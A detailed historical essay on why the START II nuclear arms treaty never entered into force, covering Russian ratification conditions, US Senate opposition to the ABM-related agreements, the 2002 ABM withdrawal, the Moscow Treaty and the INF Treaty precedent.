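Putin's main argument was the familiar one that Russia would give up little, because it already planned to retire its old missiles by 2007. Russia had about 6,000 strategic warheads, but most of the force was 20 to 30 years old, and some Russian experts expected the country to have as few as 1,000 reliable warheads within ten years. Andrei Kokoshin, a deputy who supported Putin, compared the missiles to an old car that costs more to maintain each year, and argued that a few modern missiles able to get through a missile defence would deter an attack better.

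The treaty would also reduce American forces. A 1999 defence law kept them at START I levels, about 6,000 warheads, until START II took effect. Woolf and Goldman observed that the treaty had originally mattered more to the United States, but that Russia's decline had made it militarily more important to Russia.

Ratification also seemed to clear the way for START III. On the day of the vote, Putin offered to cut each side to 1,500 warheads, well below the 2,000 to 2,500 agreed at Helsinki, and the State Department said the two governments could now move faster towards negotiations.

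Finally, ratification would shift blame to Washington. The US Senate had rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, and the Duma approved it without conditions on 21 April 2000, a week after approving START II and just before an international conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Putin said that the United States would have to choose between giving up its national missile defence and being "obviously to blame" for destroying strategic stability. Russian diplomats asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to distribute Putin's statement on the START II vote to all member states, which it did as *Communication of 17 April 2000 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2000).

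Only some of these benefits required START II to enter into force. The cuts in American forces did, but Russia could win diplomatic credit and strengthen its case for START III talks just by voting to ratify. It also risked very little if the United States failed to respond. On 15 April Putin said that Russia would not retire any missile early unless the Americans met their side of the bargain. Ratifying with an unmet entry condition was therefore reasonable for a government concerned with its reputation, but it was a poor way to obtain the cuts.

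### The leverage argument

Putin's government also presented ratification as a way to protect the ABM Treaty. The United States had pressed for START II for years, and once Russia ratified it, the Americans would risk losing it if they left the ABM Treaty. Woolf and Goldman believed this argument helped win over the Duma.

Some critics replied that Moscow had waited too long. Before the vote, the Russian arms control researcher Pavel Podvig (2000) argued in *Ratification of START II Does Not Make Sense* that Washington had long known Russian forces would shrink with or without the treaty, and therefore cared much less about START II than about missile defence. Podvig wrote that ratifying had made sense two or three years earlier, but that under the Duma's conditions it would not bring the treaty into force. Podvig proposed that both countries withdraw START II and negotiate deeper cuts based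 on START I.

The evidence mostly supports this objection. Putin based his case to the Duma on the claim that Russia would retire the missiles anyway, and Russia's offer of 1,500 warheads showed that it wanted to go far below the START II ceiling. Both made the treaty easier for Russia to accept but less useful as a bargaining chip with the United States. START II still had some value to the United States, because it would have stopped Russia from putting several warheads on its new land-based missiles. But the United States now had to weigh that benefit against a national missile defence, which had gained support in Congress.

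It is less certain that the leverage would have worked earlier. Woolf and Goldman thought the Senate might have accepted START II and the 1997 agreements as a package in 1997 or 1998, when support for the treaty was strong. But even when senators approved START II in 1996, they insisted on keeping the right to leave the ABM Treaty. An earlier Russian vote might have brought START II into force but would not necessarily have kept the United States in the ABM Treaty.

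The design of the law weakened the leverage further. The exit condition could deter the United States only if START II was already in force, because only then would the Americans have working limits on Russian missiles to lose. Article 9 kept the treaty from entering into force until the Senate approved texts that many of its members opposed. Two days before the Duma voted, Cirincione and Wolfsthal (2000), in *START II Nears Ratification, Implementation Still at Risk*, considered Senate rejection "all but certain." An American president who left the ABM Treaty before the Senate acted would therefore give up only the prospect of START II.

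Putin's wider threat put more at risk because it extended to treaties already in force. But carrying it out would also have hurt Russia, because START I limited an American force that Russia could no longer afford to match. Without START I, no treaty would have limited American long-range warheads.

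## 1997–2001: why the United States never met the conditions

The US Senate never voted on the 1997 New York agreements, though short accounts of START II often say it refused to approve them. Neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush submitted them. According to Woolf, Clinton held them back because he feared the Senate would defeat them. Bush wanted to move beyond the ABM Treaty and had no use for agreements that would preserve it. Russia's ratification law made the exchange of instruments depend on American approval of the agreements, so START II could not enter into force.

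### How the Senate secured a vote

Clinton had at first hoped to avoid a Senate vote on the missile defence texts. His administration argued that the succession memorandum changed nothing of substance in the ABM Treaty, because the successor states together could still defend only one area. It also claimed that the president alone decides which states inherit the treaties of a dissolved state. This had some support in precedent, since the Senate had not asked to review similar arrangements for the Soviet treaties on intermediate-range missiles and on conventional forces in Europe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000).

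Many members of Congress replied that the memorandum would give treaty rights and duties to states that had never held them and change the territory the treaty covered. Some also wanted to use a debate on the memorandum to reopen the whole ABM Treaty.

The administration conceded in 1996 that the first demarcation statement changed the ABM Treaty, but suggested that Congress had already approved the change because a recent defence law used the same limits on test targets. Congress rejected this argument, and in March 1997 Clinton agreed to submit both statements to the Senate.

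Senators used an unrelated treaty to get a vote on the memorandum as well. The Flank Document amended the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and Clinton wanted it in force partly because it would ease NATO enlargement. The Senate attached a condition that he could not complete ratification of the document until he certified that he would submit any agreement on ABM succession to the Senate. The administration did not have the votes to remove the condition, and the Senate approved the Flank Document by 100 votes to 0 on 14 May 1997 (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 67*). In his *Message to the Senate on Conditions to the Flank Document* (1997), Clinton objected that the condition was "substantively unrelated" to the treaty but gave the certification, without saying when he would submit the memorandum.

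### The package and the 34 votes

Clinton planned to submit the 1997 agreements to the Senate as a package after Russia had ratified START II. The plan relied on the popularity of START II, which had won 87 votes there in 1996, whereas the ABM Treaty had determined opponents. Woolf and Goldman explain that the administration hoped senators with only mild doubts about the ABM Treaty would accept the whole package to bring START II into force.

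The plan left the timing to the Duma, which did not vote until April 2000. It also required approval by two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 voted. Republicans held 55 seats after the 1996 elections, so the package would have needed at least 22 Republican votes even with every Democrat in favour.

Packaging START II with agreements on the ABM Treaty could win over senators who valued START II more than they disliked the ABM Treaty, but senators with the opposite priorities would vote against both. Woolf and Goldman judged that by 2000 hostility to the ABM Treaty's limits might well outweigh support for START II.

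### Why senators opposed the missile defence texts

Some senators objected to any new limits on theatre defences. The administration pointed out that all six systems in its main programme could go ahead under the demarcation statements. Critics still feared that the United States would weaken its own designs to avoid arguments with Russia. For example, each government would have to declare every year whether it planned faster interceptors, and officials might drop a useful project rather than change the declaration.

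Critics also disliked the ban on space-based theatre defences, because American plans could change. The administration answered that the ABM Treaty already banned them in practice. A strategic missile spends longer above the atmosphere than a theatre missile and is therefore easier to hit from space, so any space-based interceptor that could hit a theatre missile could also hit a strategic one.

A larger dispute was over whether the ABM Treaty still existed. Several prominent senators argued in a 1998 letter that it had stopped binding the United States when the Soviet Union collapsed. Rivkin and Casey (2000) later defended this position in *Six Reasons Why Arms Control Advocates Are Wrong*. On this view, the memorandum would create a new treaty with four countries, and if the Senate rejected it, the United States could build a national missile defence without having to withdraw from any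 treaty.

This gave opponents an unusual reason to want a vote. In a January 1998 letter to Clinton (Acronym Institute, 1998), Jesse Helms, who still chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said the committee would not consider the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until the Senate had voted on the ABM texts and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A year later he demanded the ABM texts by 1 June 1999. The Arms Control Association reported that he hoped to defeat the ABM Treaty and "toss it into the dustbin of history".

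Clinton let the deadline pass. His administration maintained that the ABM Treaty would survive even if the Senate rejected the memorandum. On 21 May 1998 he had written to Congress that the United States and Russia were "clearly" parties to the treaty, as Cerniello (1998) reported in *Administration, Congress Continue Debate Over Membership, Future of ABM Treaty*. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, saw the administration's position as a way to make a Senate defeat meaningless. In *The White House End Run (Again) Around the Senate* (1999), he urged senators to attach conditions to other treaties until Clinton submitted the texts.

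The claim that the ABM Treaty had lapsed was weaker than its supporters suggested. The United States had kept other arms treaties with the Soviet Union in force after 1991, and Bush later gave formal notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which would have been unnecessary if it had already ended. But a Senate vote against the memorandum would have given the claim much more political force. Clinton therefore risked losing the ABM Treaty as well as START II if he submitted the package and the Senate rejected it, while doing nothing left the ABM Treaty in operation and kept only START II from entering into force.

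### Support for missile defence grows

In March 1998, Senators Thad Cochran and Daniel Inouye introduced a bill to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. Supporters fell one vote short of bringing it to the floor in May and again in September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Signs Controversial NMD Legislation*.

Two events in between strengthened their case. In July a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, reported on the long-range missile threat to the United States. Helms later summarised the report as finding that North Korea and Iran were within five years of having missiles able to reach the continental United States. North Korea then tested its Taepo Dong-1 missile. Neither event changed the result in September, but in January 1999 the administration added $6.6 billion to its plans for a national missile defence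 through 2005 and said it would seek changes to the ABM Treaty.

The Senate passed an amended version of the bill 97 to 3 in March 1999, and the House passed its own version 317 to 105, according to the Heritage Foundation's *White House Steps Back from National Missile Defense*. Clinton signed the final version into law in July.

The Senate vote makes opposition to the ABM Treaty look stronger than it was, because two amendments had made the bill acceptable to the treaty's supporters. As amended, the *National Missile Defense Act of 1999* made deployment depend on yearly funding decisions and committed the United States to seek further negotiated cuts in Russian nuclear forces. In his *Statement on National Missile Defense Legislation* (1999), Clinton said that no decision to deploy had been made and called the ABM Treaty "a cornerstone of strategic stability". The 1998 votes are a better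 guide to the opposition, since Clinton opposed that year's version of the bill and 59 senators still voted to take it up.

The ABM Treaty's central rule forbade the system that Congress now wanted to build, so the United States could carry out the law's policy only if Russia agreed to change the treaty or the United States withdrew from it.

### Three ways forward after Russia's vote

When the Duma approved START II in April 2000, Clinton had nine months left in office. Woolf and Goldman examined what the United States could do next.

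Senate approval of the whole package would have met Russia's condition for START II to enter into force, but Woolf and Goldman thought opponents could probably find the 34 votes to defeat it. If the Senate rejected the package, START II could enter into force only if Russia's parliament changed its ratification law, and deputies might refuse if they saw the Senate's vote as an attack on the ABM Treaty.

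**Submitting only the START II Protocol** could have failed too, although it looked easier because the Protocol mainly changed dates. Senators had been demanding the ABM texts for years, and some might have voted against the Protocol in protest if those texts were left out. Approval would also have left Russia's condition unmet. Limits on national missile defence might have persuaded Russia to relax that condition, but they would have faced the same opposition in the Senate.

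A proposed "grand compromise" would have set aside START II and the 1997 agreements. The United States would accept a START III treaty with lower ceilings than it wanted, and Russia would accept changes to the ABM Treaty that allowed one missile defence site in Alaska. Supporters hoped to win votes from both senators who wanted deeper cuts and senators who wanted a limited defence. The two governments and the plan's Senate opponents held positions that left little room for agreement.

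| | Clinton administration | Russian government | Senate opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| START III ceiling | 2,000–2,500 warheads | 1,500 or fewer | Several senators refused to go below 2,000–2,500 |
| Missile defence | One site in Alaska with 100 interceptors, perhaps more later | A joint defence of Europe against shorter-range missiles | Wider defences, including interceptors at sea and sensors in space |
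| ABM Treaty | Amend it and keep it | Keep it unchanged | Leave it or treat it as lapsed |

The American military resisted cuts below 2,500 warheads. In May 2000 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told senators they were comfortable with that number but had not studied the effects of going lower and would not recommend it until they had.

Clinton and Putin met in Moscow in June 2000. They agreed that the spread of missiles had changed the security environment and that the ABM Treaty could be amended, but Putin did not accept that the new threats justified amending it. Clinton said that a ceiling of 1,500 warheads would require new American strategic plans, which would be easier to draw up once the United States knew what part missile defence would play. In November Putin offered to go to 1,500 or below if the United States kept to the ABM Treaty, but Clinton did not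 reply directly.

The two parts of the bargain also conflicted, because the deep cuts that Russia wanted would have made the Alaska site more dangerous to Russia. If a tenth of Russia's warheads survived a first strike and each of the 100 interceptors had an 80% chance of success, the site would stop about a third of the retaliation from a force of 2,500 warheads, but more than half from a force of 1,500. Clinton's officials added to the concern by saying that the United States might return in 2001 to ask for more interceptors and for sensors in space.

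Both governments had reasons to wait. Many American officials expected Russia to settle with Clinton, because the next president might leave the ABM Treaty. Some Russian analysts believed that no American president would accept the diplomatic consequences of leaving, and that Russia could therefore stop the Alaska site just by refusing to negotiate.

Any deal would still have needed the Senate's approval. In April 2000, 25 senators wrote to Clinton to oppose an agreement that would renew the ABM restrictions in exchange for Russian consent to a limited defence. They were nine short of the 34 needed to block a treaty, but Helms could stop one earlier, in committee. On 26 April, in a speech printed as *Negotiations with Russia on a Revised U.S.-Soviet ABM Treaty* (2000), he told the Senate that any modified ABM Treaty from the Clinton administration would be "dead on arrival". He argued that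 the planned deal would rule out sea-based interceptors and other parts of an effective defence, and that the decision belonged to the next president.

The Washington Times (2000) reported that Albright rejected the idea of a pause the next day, after talks with the Russian foreign minister. But Helms had made the administration's position very difficult. In the same speech, he complained that Clinton had still not submitted the 1997 agreements, which Helms wanted to bring to a vote and expected to defeat. He also refused to consider the deal Clinton hoped to negotiate in their place. Cirincione and Wolfsthal had concluded two weeks earlier that Russia would reject any agreement the Senate was likely to accept.

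### The floor on American forces

Meanwhile, Congress passed defence laws that, from fiscal year 1998, barred the president from cutting deployed strategic forces below START I levels until START II entered into force. According to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Bill Bars Unilateral Nuclear Reductions, Orders Posture Review* (2000), Congress meant to put pressure on Russia, which could not afford to match those levels, to ratify the treaty.

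Once Russia had ratified, this pressure served no purpose. START II now depended on agreements that Clinton would not submit and the Senate would probably reject, so Congress was holding American forces at a level that neither it nor the military thought necessary. Officials had testified in 1999 that cutting the Trident fleet from 18 missile submarines to 14 would save $5–6 billion through 2005. Congress then allowed an exception for the submarines if the president certified that several conditions were met, according to the Arms Control Association's *Compromise Reached on Trident Subs* (1999).

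Senator Bob Kerrey, a Democrat, tried every year to repeal the floor. His proposal gained support after Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised in May 2000 to cut American forces without waiting for a treaty. Senator John Warner, a Republican, proposed instead to lift the floor only after a review of nuclear policy, which would have left the decision to the next president. The Senate preferred Warner's version, but House and Senate negotiators removed it, and Clinton signed a law in October that kept the floor. Woolf and Goldman describe that law as permitting cuts if the review recommended them. Their description matches the amendment that the Arms Control Association says was removed, so the Association's account is probably more accurate.

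Bush's promise further weakened the case for START II. If the United States could cut its forces on its own, it had less need for a treaty that came with conditions about missile defence. Some supporters of unilateral cuts saw an advantage in leaving START II unfinished, because Russia could not threaten to withdraw from a treaty that was not in force.

After Bush took office, Helms stopped asking for a vote. According to Bleek, on 12 March 2001 he urged the new secretary of state, Colin Powell, to formally reject the 1997 ABM package and the test ban treaty. The administration neither rejected the package nor submitted it to the Senate. On 1 May Bush said that the United States had to move beyond the ABM Treaty's limits, which left little reason to ask the Senate to approve agreements designed to preserve them.

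### Could an earlier vote have succeeded?

Woolf and Goldman think the Senate might have approved the package in 1997 or 1998. The evidence cannot settle the question, but their view has some support because the Rumsfeld commission did not report, and North Korea did not test its missile, until the summer of 1998.

But organised opposition to the ABM Treaty began before either event. Thirteen Republican senators had written to Clinton opposing it in 1995. The first vote on the Cochran bill, in which 59 senators supported a national missile defence, came two months before the Rumsfeld report. Not all 59 would have voted against the 1997 agreements, but 34 of them would have been enough to block them. In January 1998 Helms was already demanding a vote, which suggests he expected to win it.

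Submitting the package early would also have made it much less appealing. If Clinton had gone to the Senate before the Duma voted, he would have had to ask sceptical senators to accept limits on missile defence in return for a treaty that Russia might still reject.

The Senate would probably have approved the Protocol alone in those years. The full package had a better chance than in 2000, but its defeat still seems more likely than not. If the Senate had approved the full package, the United States would have met Russia's entry condition in advance, and the two governments could have exchanged instruments soon after Putin signed the ratification law in May 2000. Bush would then have had to weigh leaving the ABM Treaty against losing a START II already in force.

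## 2001–2003: the United States leaves the ABM Treaty and Russia drops START II

George W. Bush wanted Russia and the United States to leave the ABM Treaty together. At Genoa in July 2001, he and Putin agreed to hold talks on both offensive and defensive weapons, and American officials proposed that the two countries withdraw jointly or set the treaty aside. Russia wanted to keep some form of treaty and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense*, may have been willing to permit more testing and loosen the 1997 limits on test targets. Clinton had wanted to amend the treaty and might have accepted such an offer, but Bush wanted no limits on missile defence, so he proposed no amendments.

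The attacks of 11 September 2001 brought the two governments closer. Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone Bush, and Russia shared intelligence on Afghanistan. In Washington on 13 November, Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. Putin answered that Russia was ready to cut its own by at least a factor of three, which meant going from about 6,000 to 2,000 or fewer. Both offers were far below START II's ceiling of 3,500, but the two presidents still disagreed about the ABM Treaty.

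### The American notice and Putin's reply

On 13 December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the ABM Treaty. It sent the same note to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, so it did not have to decide which of them had inherited the treaty from the Soviet Union.

The note gave the reasons for withdrawal, as Article XV required. It said that states and other groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had recently shown they were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. The United States had therefore concluded that it needed to defend its territory, its forces abroad and its allies against missiles. The argument about terrorism was weaker than the one about missiles, because the September attackers had used airliners, which no missile defence could have stopped. But the judgement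 was for the United States to make, and Putin accepted its right to withdraw.

Putin called the decision "mistaken" the same day, but said it did not threaten Russia's security because Russia had long been able to overcome missile defences. He asked for a legally binding treaty that would reduce each side to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads, but did not mention START II.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the White House called Putin in the days before the announcement and that officials from both governments worked together on statements that would protect the relationship. Igor Sergeyev, the former defence minister, said the withdrawal would create no military problems for Russia for 10 to 15 years. Nikolai Sokov, a researcher at the Monterey Institute, wrote that month that a Russian nuclear build-up was "completely out of the question" (Sokov, 2001). The Duma, however, passed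 a resolution calling the withdrawal "mistaken and destabilizing".

Woolf records that Bush at first intended to make the American cuts without a treaty. He later agreed to sign one, which gave Putin something to show for his restraint. The two presidents signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, on 24 May 2002.

### June 2002: one withdrawal and one declaration

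The American withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Bush said the task now was to build defences against limited missile attacks. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote in the next day's Wall Street Journal that work on interceptor silos in Alaska would begin on 15 June. Both texts appear in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002).

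The Russian Foreign Ministry issued its statement on START II on 14 June. It recalled that Russia had ratified START II and the 1997 New York agreements in May 2000, on the understanding that the United States would do the same. But the United States had declined to ratify them and had left the ABM Treaty. Russia therefore noted "the absence of any prerequisites" for START II's entry into force and no longer considered itself bound by the duty to refrain from acts that would deprive the treaty of its object and purpose. Russia had the statement circulated at the United Nations, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 June 2002* (2002).

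The complaint about ratification was only partly accurate, since the Senate had approved the original START II and no president had asked it to vote on the 1997 agreements.

The duty that Russia renounced comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A country that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A country that has already expressed its consent to be bound has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed.

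The rule for signatories fits Russia better. Putin had signed the ratification law, but Russia would have expressed its consent to be bound only by exchanging instruments of ratification with the United States. In the statement of 14 June, Russia did not explicitly say that it would never become a party, but the statement is hard to read any other way. Even under the rule for countries that have consented, Russia could have argued that entry into force had been unduly delayed, because more than nine years had passed since signature.

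Article 18 had required Russia only to avoid defeating START II's purpose, not to obey the treaty as if it were in force. *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002) says that Russia no longer felt obliged to avoid actions the treaty forbade, which makes the duty sound broader than it was. The treaty's deadlines were still years away, so Russia could keep its SS-18s in 2002 without defeating its purpose. Deploying many new land-based missiles with multiple warheads might have defeated it, but Russia could not afford to do that soon. Boese was right to call the declaration "more symbolic than substantive".

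The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which was in force, but START II had never entered into force, so describing these events as a mutual withdrawal is inaccurate. Russia cited the missing prerequisites for START II's entry into force, not the exit condition in its ratification law.

Russian officials disagreed about whether the declaration was a response to the American withdrawal. The defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, denied that Russia was retaliating and said that the American defence system "exists in virtual space, not in reality", according to the environmental organisation Bellona (2002). But the Duma had proposed that Russia free itself from START II in response to the withdrawal, and the Foreign Ministry issued its statement one day after the ABM Treaty ended. The government probably chose a response that would register its objection while giving up almost nothing. The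 State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, told reporters, "We knew they were going to do this."

### START I and the threats Russia did not carry out

In 2000, Putin had threatened to abandon the whole system of treaties on strategic and conventional weapons. In an interview that June, he extended the threat to the 1987 treaty banning American and Russian intermediate-range missiles. Other Russian officials suggested putting several warheads on new land-based missiles or changing where Russia deployed its shorter-range nuclear weapons. When the ABM Treaty ended, Russia did not withdraw from any treaty then in force.

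Russia's decision to stay in START I is especially informative because the Soviet Union had tied that treaty to the ABM Treaty before signing it. On 13 June 1991, eleven years before the American withdrawal took effect, Soviet negotiators read out a statement that START I could be "effective and viable only under conditions of compliance" with the ABM Treaty. They added that the extraordinary events allowing a country to leave START I would include withdrawal from the ABM Treaty or a material breach of it.

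American negotiators rejected this the same day. They said the Soviet claims had no legal or military foundation, but conceded that the United States could not limit the Soviet right to leave if Moscow believed its supreme interests were in danger. Both statements are in FAS's *Joint Statements* (1991). The Soviet statement worked as an exit condition. The event it described took place in 2002, but Russia chose not to withdraw from START I. Three weeks before that event, the two governments had agreed in Article II of the Moscow Treaty that START I remained in force.

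Russia had good reasons to stay in START I. On 5 December 2001, eight days before the American notice, the two countries had announced that they had completed the cuts the treaty required. Staying therefore required no further cuts from Russia, while leaving would have ended its inspections of American forces and the limits on them. Russia also lacked the money for a buildup and was building fewer than ten SS-27 missiles a year. The Congressional Research Service estimated that even with three warheads on each of its newer missiles, Russia's land-based force would probably fall from more than 3,500 warheads to under 1,000 by the end of the decade.

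When the United States left the ABM Treaty, the exit condition attached to START I let Russia decide that the treaty was still worth keeping. Russia had no such choice with START II, because the entry condition had kept that treaty from entering into force. Russia might have left START II even if it had been in force, because by 2002 START I required no further cuts, whereas START II would have obliged Russia to give up all its land-based missiles with multiple warheads by the end of 2007.

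### The Moscow Treaty compared with START II

The Moscow Treaty set a lower ceiling than START II but regulated much less. It had five short articles, while START II had detailed rules on which weapons each country had to destroy and how.

| | START II, with the 1997 Protocol | Moscow Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Final limit | 3,000–3,500 warheads | 1,700–2,200 warheads |
| Deadline | 31 December 2007 | 31 December 2012 |
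| Interim limit | 3,800–4,250 by the end of 2004 | None |
| Land-based missiles with several warheads | Banned | Allowed |
| Submarine warheads | No more than 1,750 | No separate limit |
| Destruction of missiles or silos | Required for some types | Not required |
| Verification | START I's system, with additional inspections | None of its own |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice, citing supreme interests | Three months' notice, no reason required |

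The two ceilings are not directly comparable because the Moscow Treaty did not define which warheads counted. The United States said it would count warheads on missiles in their launchers and warheads at bomber bases, apart from a small number of spares, so it would exclude warheads assigned to submarines under repair. Russia did not say how it would count its own.

The Moscow Treaty did not require either country to meet its limit before 31 December 2012, and it expired the same day unless they agreed to extend it. Until then, each could keep as many warheads as START I allowed. The American government planned to store some of the warheads it removed so it could later put them back on missiles. Russia's ratification law of 2000 had called for a successor to START II that prevented this. The Moscow Treaty allowed it, but met another of the law's demands by leaving Russia free to choose the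 structure of its forces.

The two governments planned to rely on START I for verification, but this had two weaknesses. START I was due to expire in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's limit would apply. It also dealt with missiles, submarines and bombers, and PRIO's *The 2002 Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions* questions how far it could help to check a limit on warheads. For example, a missile could still count as fully loaded under START I after the United States had removed some of its warheads.

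The presidents had promised further measures to make their forces more transparent, but these made little progress. Woolf reports that the Moscow Treaty's commission met twice in 2004 with little to discuss, and that the working group on transparency did not meet that year.

The simpler treaty was much easier to bring into force. The Senate approved it on 6 March 2003, and it entered into force that June, about a year after it was signed.

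Its largest omission was START II's ban on land-based missiles with MIRVs. George H. W. Bush had called MIRVs "the most destabilizing strategic weapons" in 1992. In 2002, Boucher said that George W. Bush was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads.

After dropping START II, Russia kept old missiles longer. By March 2005 it planned to retain 138 ten-warhead SS-18s until at least 2015, and at least one regiment of ten-warhead SS-24s. START I still restricted new deployments because, as Boese explained, Russia could put several warheads on its SS-27 only by modifying the missile and declaring it a new type. Around 2010, after START I expired, Russia began to deploy the RS-24, a related missile with multiple warheads.

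The United States voluntarily made most of the changes that START II would have required of its land-based force. It began deactivating its 50 ten-warhead MX (Peacekeeper) missiles and retired the last in 2005, but kept the silos that the treaty would have eliminated. By 2014 it had reduced its remaining land-based missiles to one warhead each. Russia kept its MIRVs, although the ban had mainly targeted Russian missiles.

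### Testing four explanations for the failure

In June 2002 Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote that Russia had placed "unacceptable conditions" on its ratification of START II, while the Russian Foreign Ministry blamed the United States for not ratifying. Two other explanations for the treaty's failure are Russian dislike of its terms and the long delay. One way to test each of these four explanations is to ask whether START II would have entered into force without that factor.

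START II probably would have entered into force without Russia's entry condition. The Senate would still have had to approve the 1997 Protocol, as Bleek pointed out, but the Protocol had a much better chance of approval alone than with the missile defence texts. Russia could plausibly have ratified without the condition in 2000, when Putin had more votes than he needed.

Powell said that START II could not enter into force because Russia had linked it both to the 1997 agreements and to the preservation of the ABM Treaty. Only the link to the 1997 agreements kept START II from entering into force. The link to the ABM Treaty was a condition under which Russia could withdraw, and it could not have prevented the exchange of instruments of ratification.

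American opposition to the ABM Treaty mattered as much as Russia's condition for START II's entry into force, and neither would have blocked START II alone. If the Senate had supported the ABM Treaty, it would probably have approved the 1997 agreements soon after Russia ratified, which would have met the condition and allowed the two governments to exchange instruments in 2000. Without the condition, senators could have approved the Protocol while still opposing the ABM Treaty. Of these two changes, only American support for the ABM Treaty would also have made the withdrawal of 2002 unlikely.

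The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty explains much less of START II's failure than its timing suggests. When Bush gave notice, START II had already been stalled for 19 months pending American action. A Russian analyst at the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, a research centre near Moscow, had predicted from the Duma's draft law that disagreements over the ABM Treaty would keep START II from taking effect. If Bush had stayed in the ABM Treaty without submitting the 1997 agreements, Russia's condition would still have gone unmet.

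Russian dislike of START II's terms mostly hurt the treaty's chances before 1997. If deputies had been content with the terms, they could have approved the treaty soon after the Senate did in January 1996. Only the exchange of ratification documents would then have remained, because the Protocol that the Senate later had to consider and the New York agreements whose ratification Russia later demanded did not yet exist. Early approval was still not certain, because deputies had other reasons to delay the treaty. By April 2000 the dislike was no longer strong enough to prevent approval.

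It may still explain why Russia gave up START II so easily. One Russian commentary, in POGO's *Withdrawal of United States from ABM Treaty*, described the American decision as a welcome chance to take back concessions that Moscow had made while in decline, and listed START II among the agreements from that period. This does not show that Putin ratified START II hoping it would fail, since his government had also hoped to use it to protect the ABM Treaty.

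The early delays probably mattered more than the later ones. The wait for START I and the Senate's dispute over government agencies helped push the Duma's debate past the December 1995 elections, which strengthened the Communists. Without those delays, START II might have entered into force on its original terms, although Yeltsin had trouble with earlier Russian parliaments too. The postponements in December 1998 and April 1999 probably made little difference, because the condition for entry into force and the Senate opposition to the missile defence texts already existed. If the Duma had voted before the air strikes on Iraq or Yugoslavia, START II would most likely have stalled a year earlier.

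Even if START II had entered into force, it might not have lasted. The Bush administration cared so little about losing the MIRV ban in 2002 that the threat of losing it would probably not have kept the United States in the ABM Treaty. Russia would then have had to choose between using its exit condition and staying in START II, as it stayed in START I. Staying would have preserved inspections and limits on American forces, but Russia would have had to scrap its SS-18s, the cheapest way to keep up its warhead numbers.

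## 1986–2026: other arms treaties tied to outside issues

When the United States left the ABM Treaty, START II ended because a condition for its entry into force was unmet, while START I survived even though Moscow had attached a condition for withdrawing from it. Two treaties are too few to separate the effect of tying a treaty to another commitment from the circumstances of 2002. Other agreements from the past forty years help because governments tied them to outside issues in different ways.

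A government can also tie a treaty to another issue without writing the tie into law, by refusing to sign or ratify until it gets what it wants on that issue. Such a political demand can block a treaty as completely as a legal condition on its entry into force, but the government can usually drop it without asking a parliament to change a law.

### The INF Treaty and missile defence

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Fourteen months before the signing, the Soviet Union had refused to agree to such a treaty unless the United States also restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's research programme on ballistic missile defence, known as Star Wars.

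Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik in October 1986 and settled most of the terms for intermediate-range missiles. Each side would keep 100 warheads on its longer-range intermediate missiles, with none in Europe. But Gorbachev offered this only as part of a package with deep cuts in long-range weapons and a rule confining SDI to the laboratory. Reagan rejected the rule, and the summit ended without an agreement. In the U.S. Department of State's text of *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he later complained that the package focused on "killing the US Strategic Defense Initiative". He considered the package a step backward because he and Gorbachev had agreed in Geneva in 1985 to seek a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles.

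Gorbachev heard several arguments against the package that winter. American visitors told Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, that the package made further progress impossible and that the two sides should negotiate each issue separately, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued publicly that SDI would never work well enough to justify holding up arms cuts. On 25 February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev recommended untying the package in a memorandum to him on the Americans' visit.

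Three days later the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov handed his American counterpart, Max Kampelman, a paper in which the Soviet leadership offered to separate medium-range missiles in Europe from the rest of the package and settle them in a separate treaty as soon as possible. The text appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It went further than the Reykjavik terms by eliminating the missiles worldwide. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. Within three years the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

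In a statement of 3 March 1987, published by the Reagan Library (1987), Reagan credited the Soviet change of position to the firmness of American allies. Firmness probably mattered, since he had conceded nothing on SDI. But Moscow also had its own reasons to want the treaty, which would remove American Pershing II missiles that could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes. If Sakharov was right about SDI, the Soviet Union had been putting off this gain to stop a system that might never exist.

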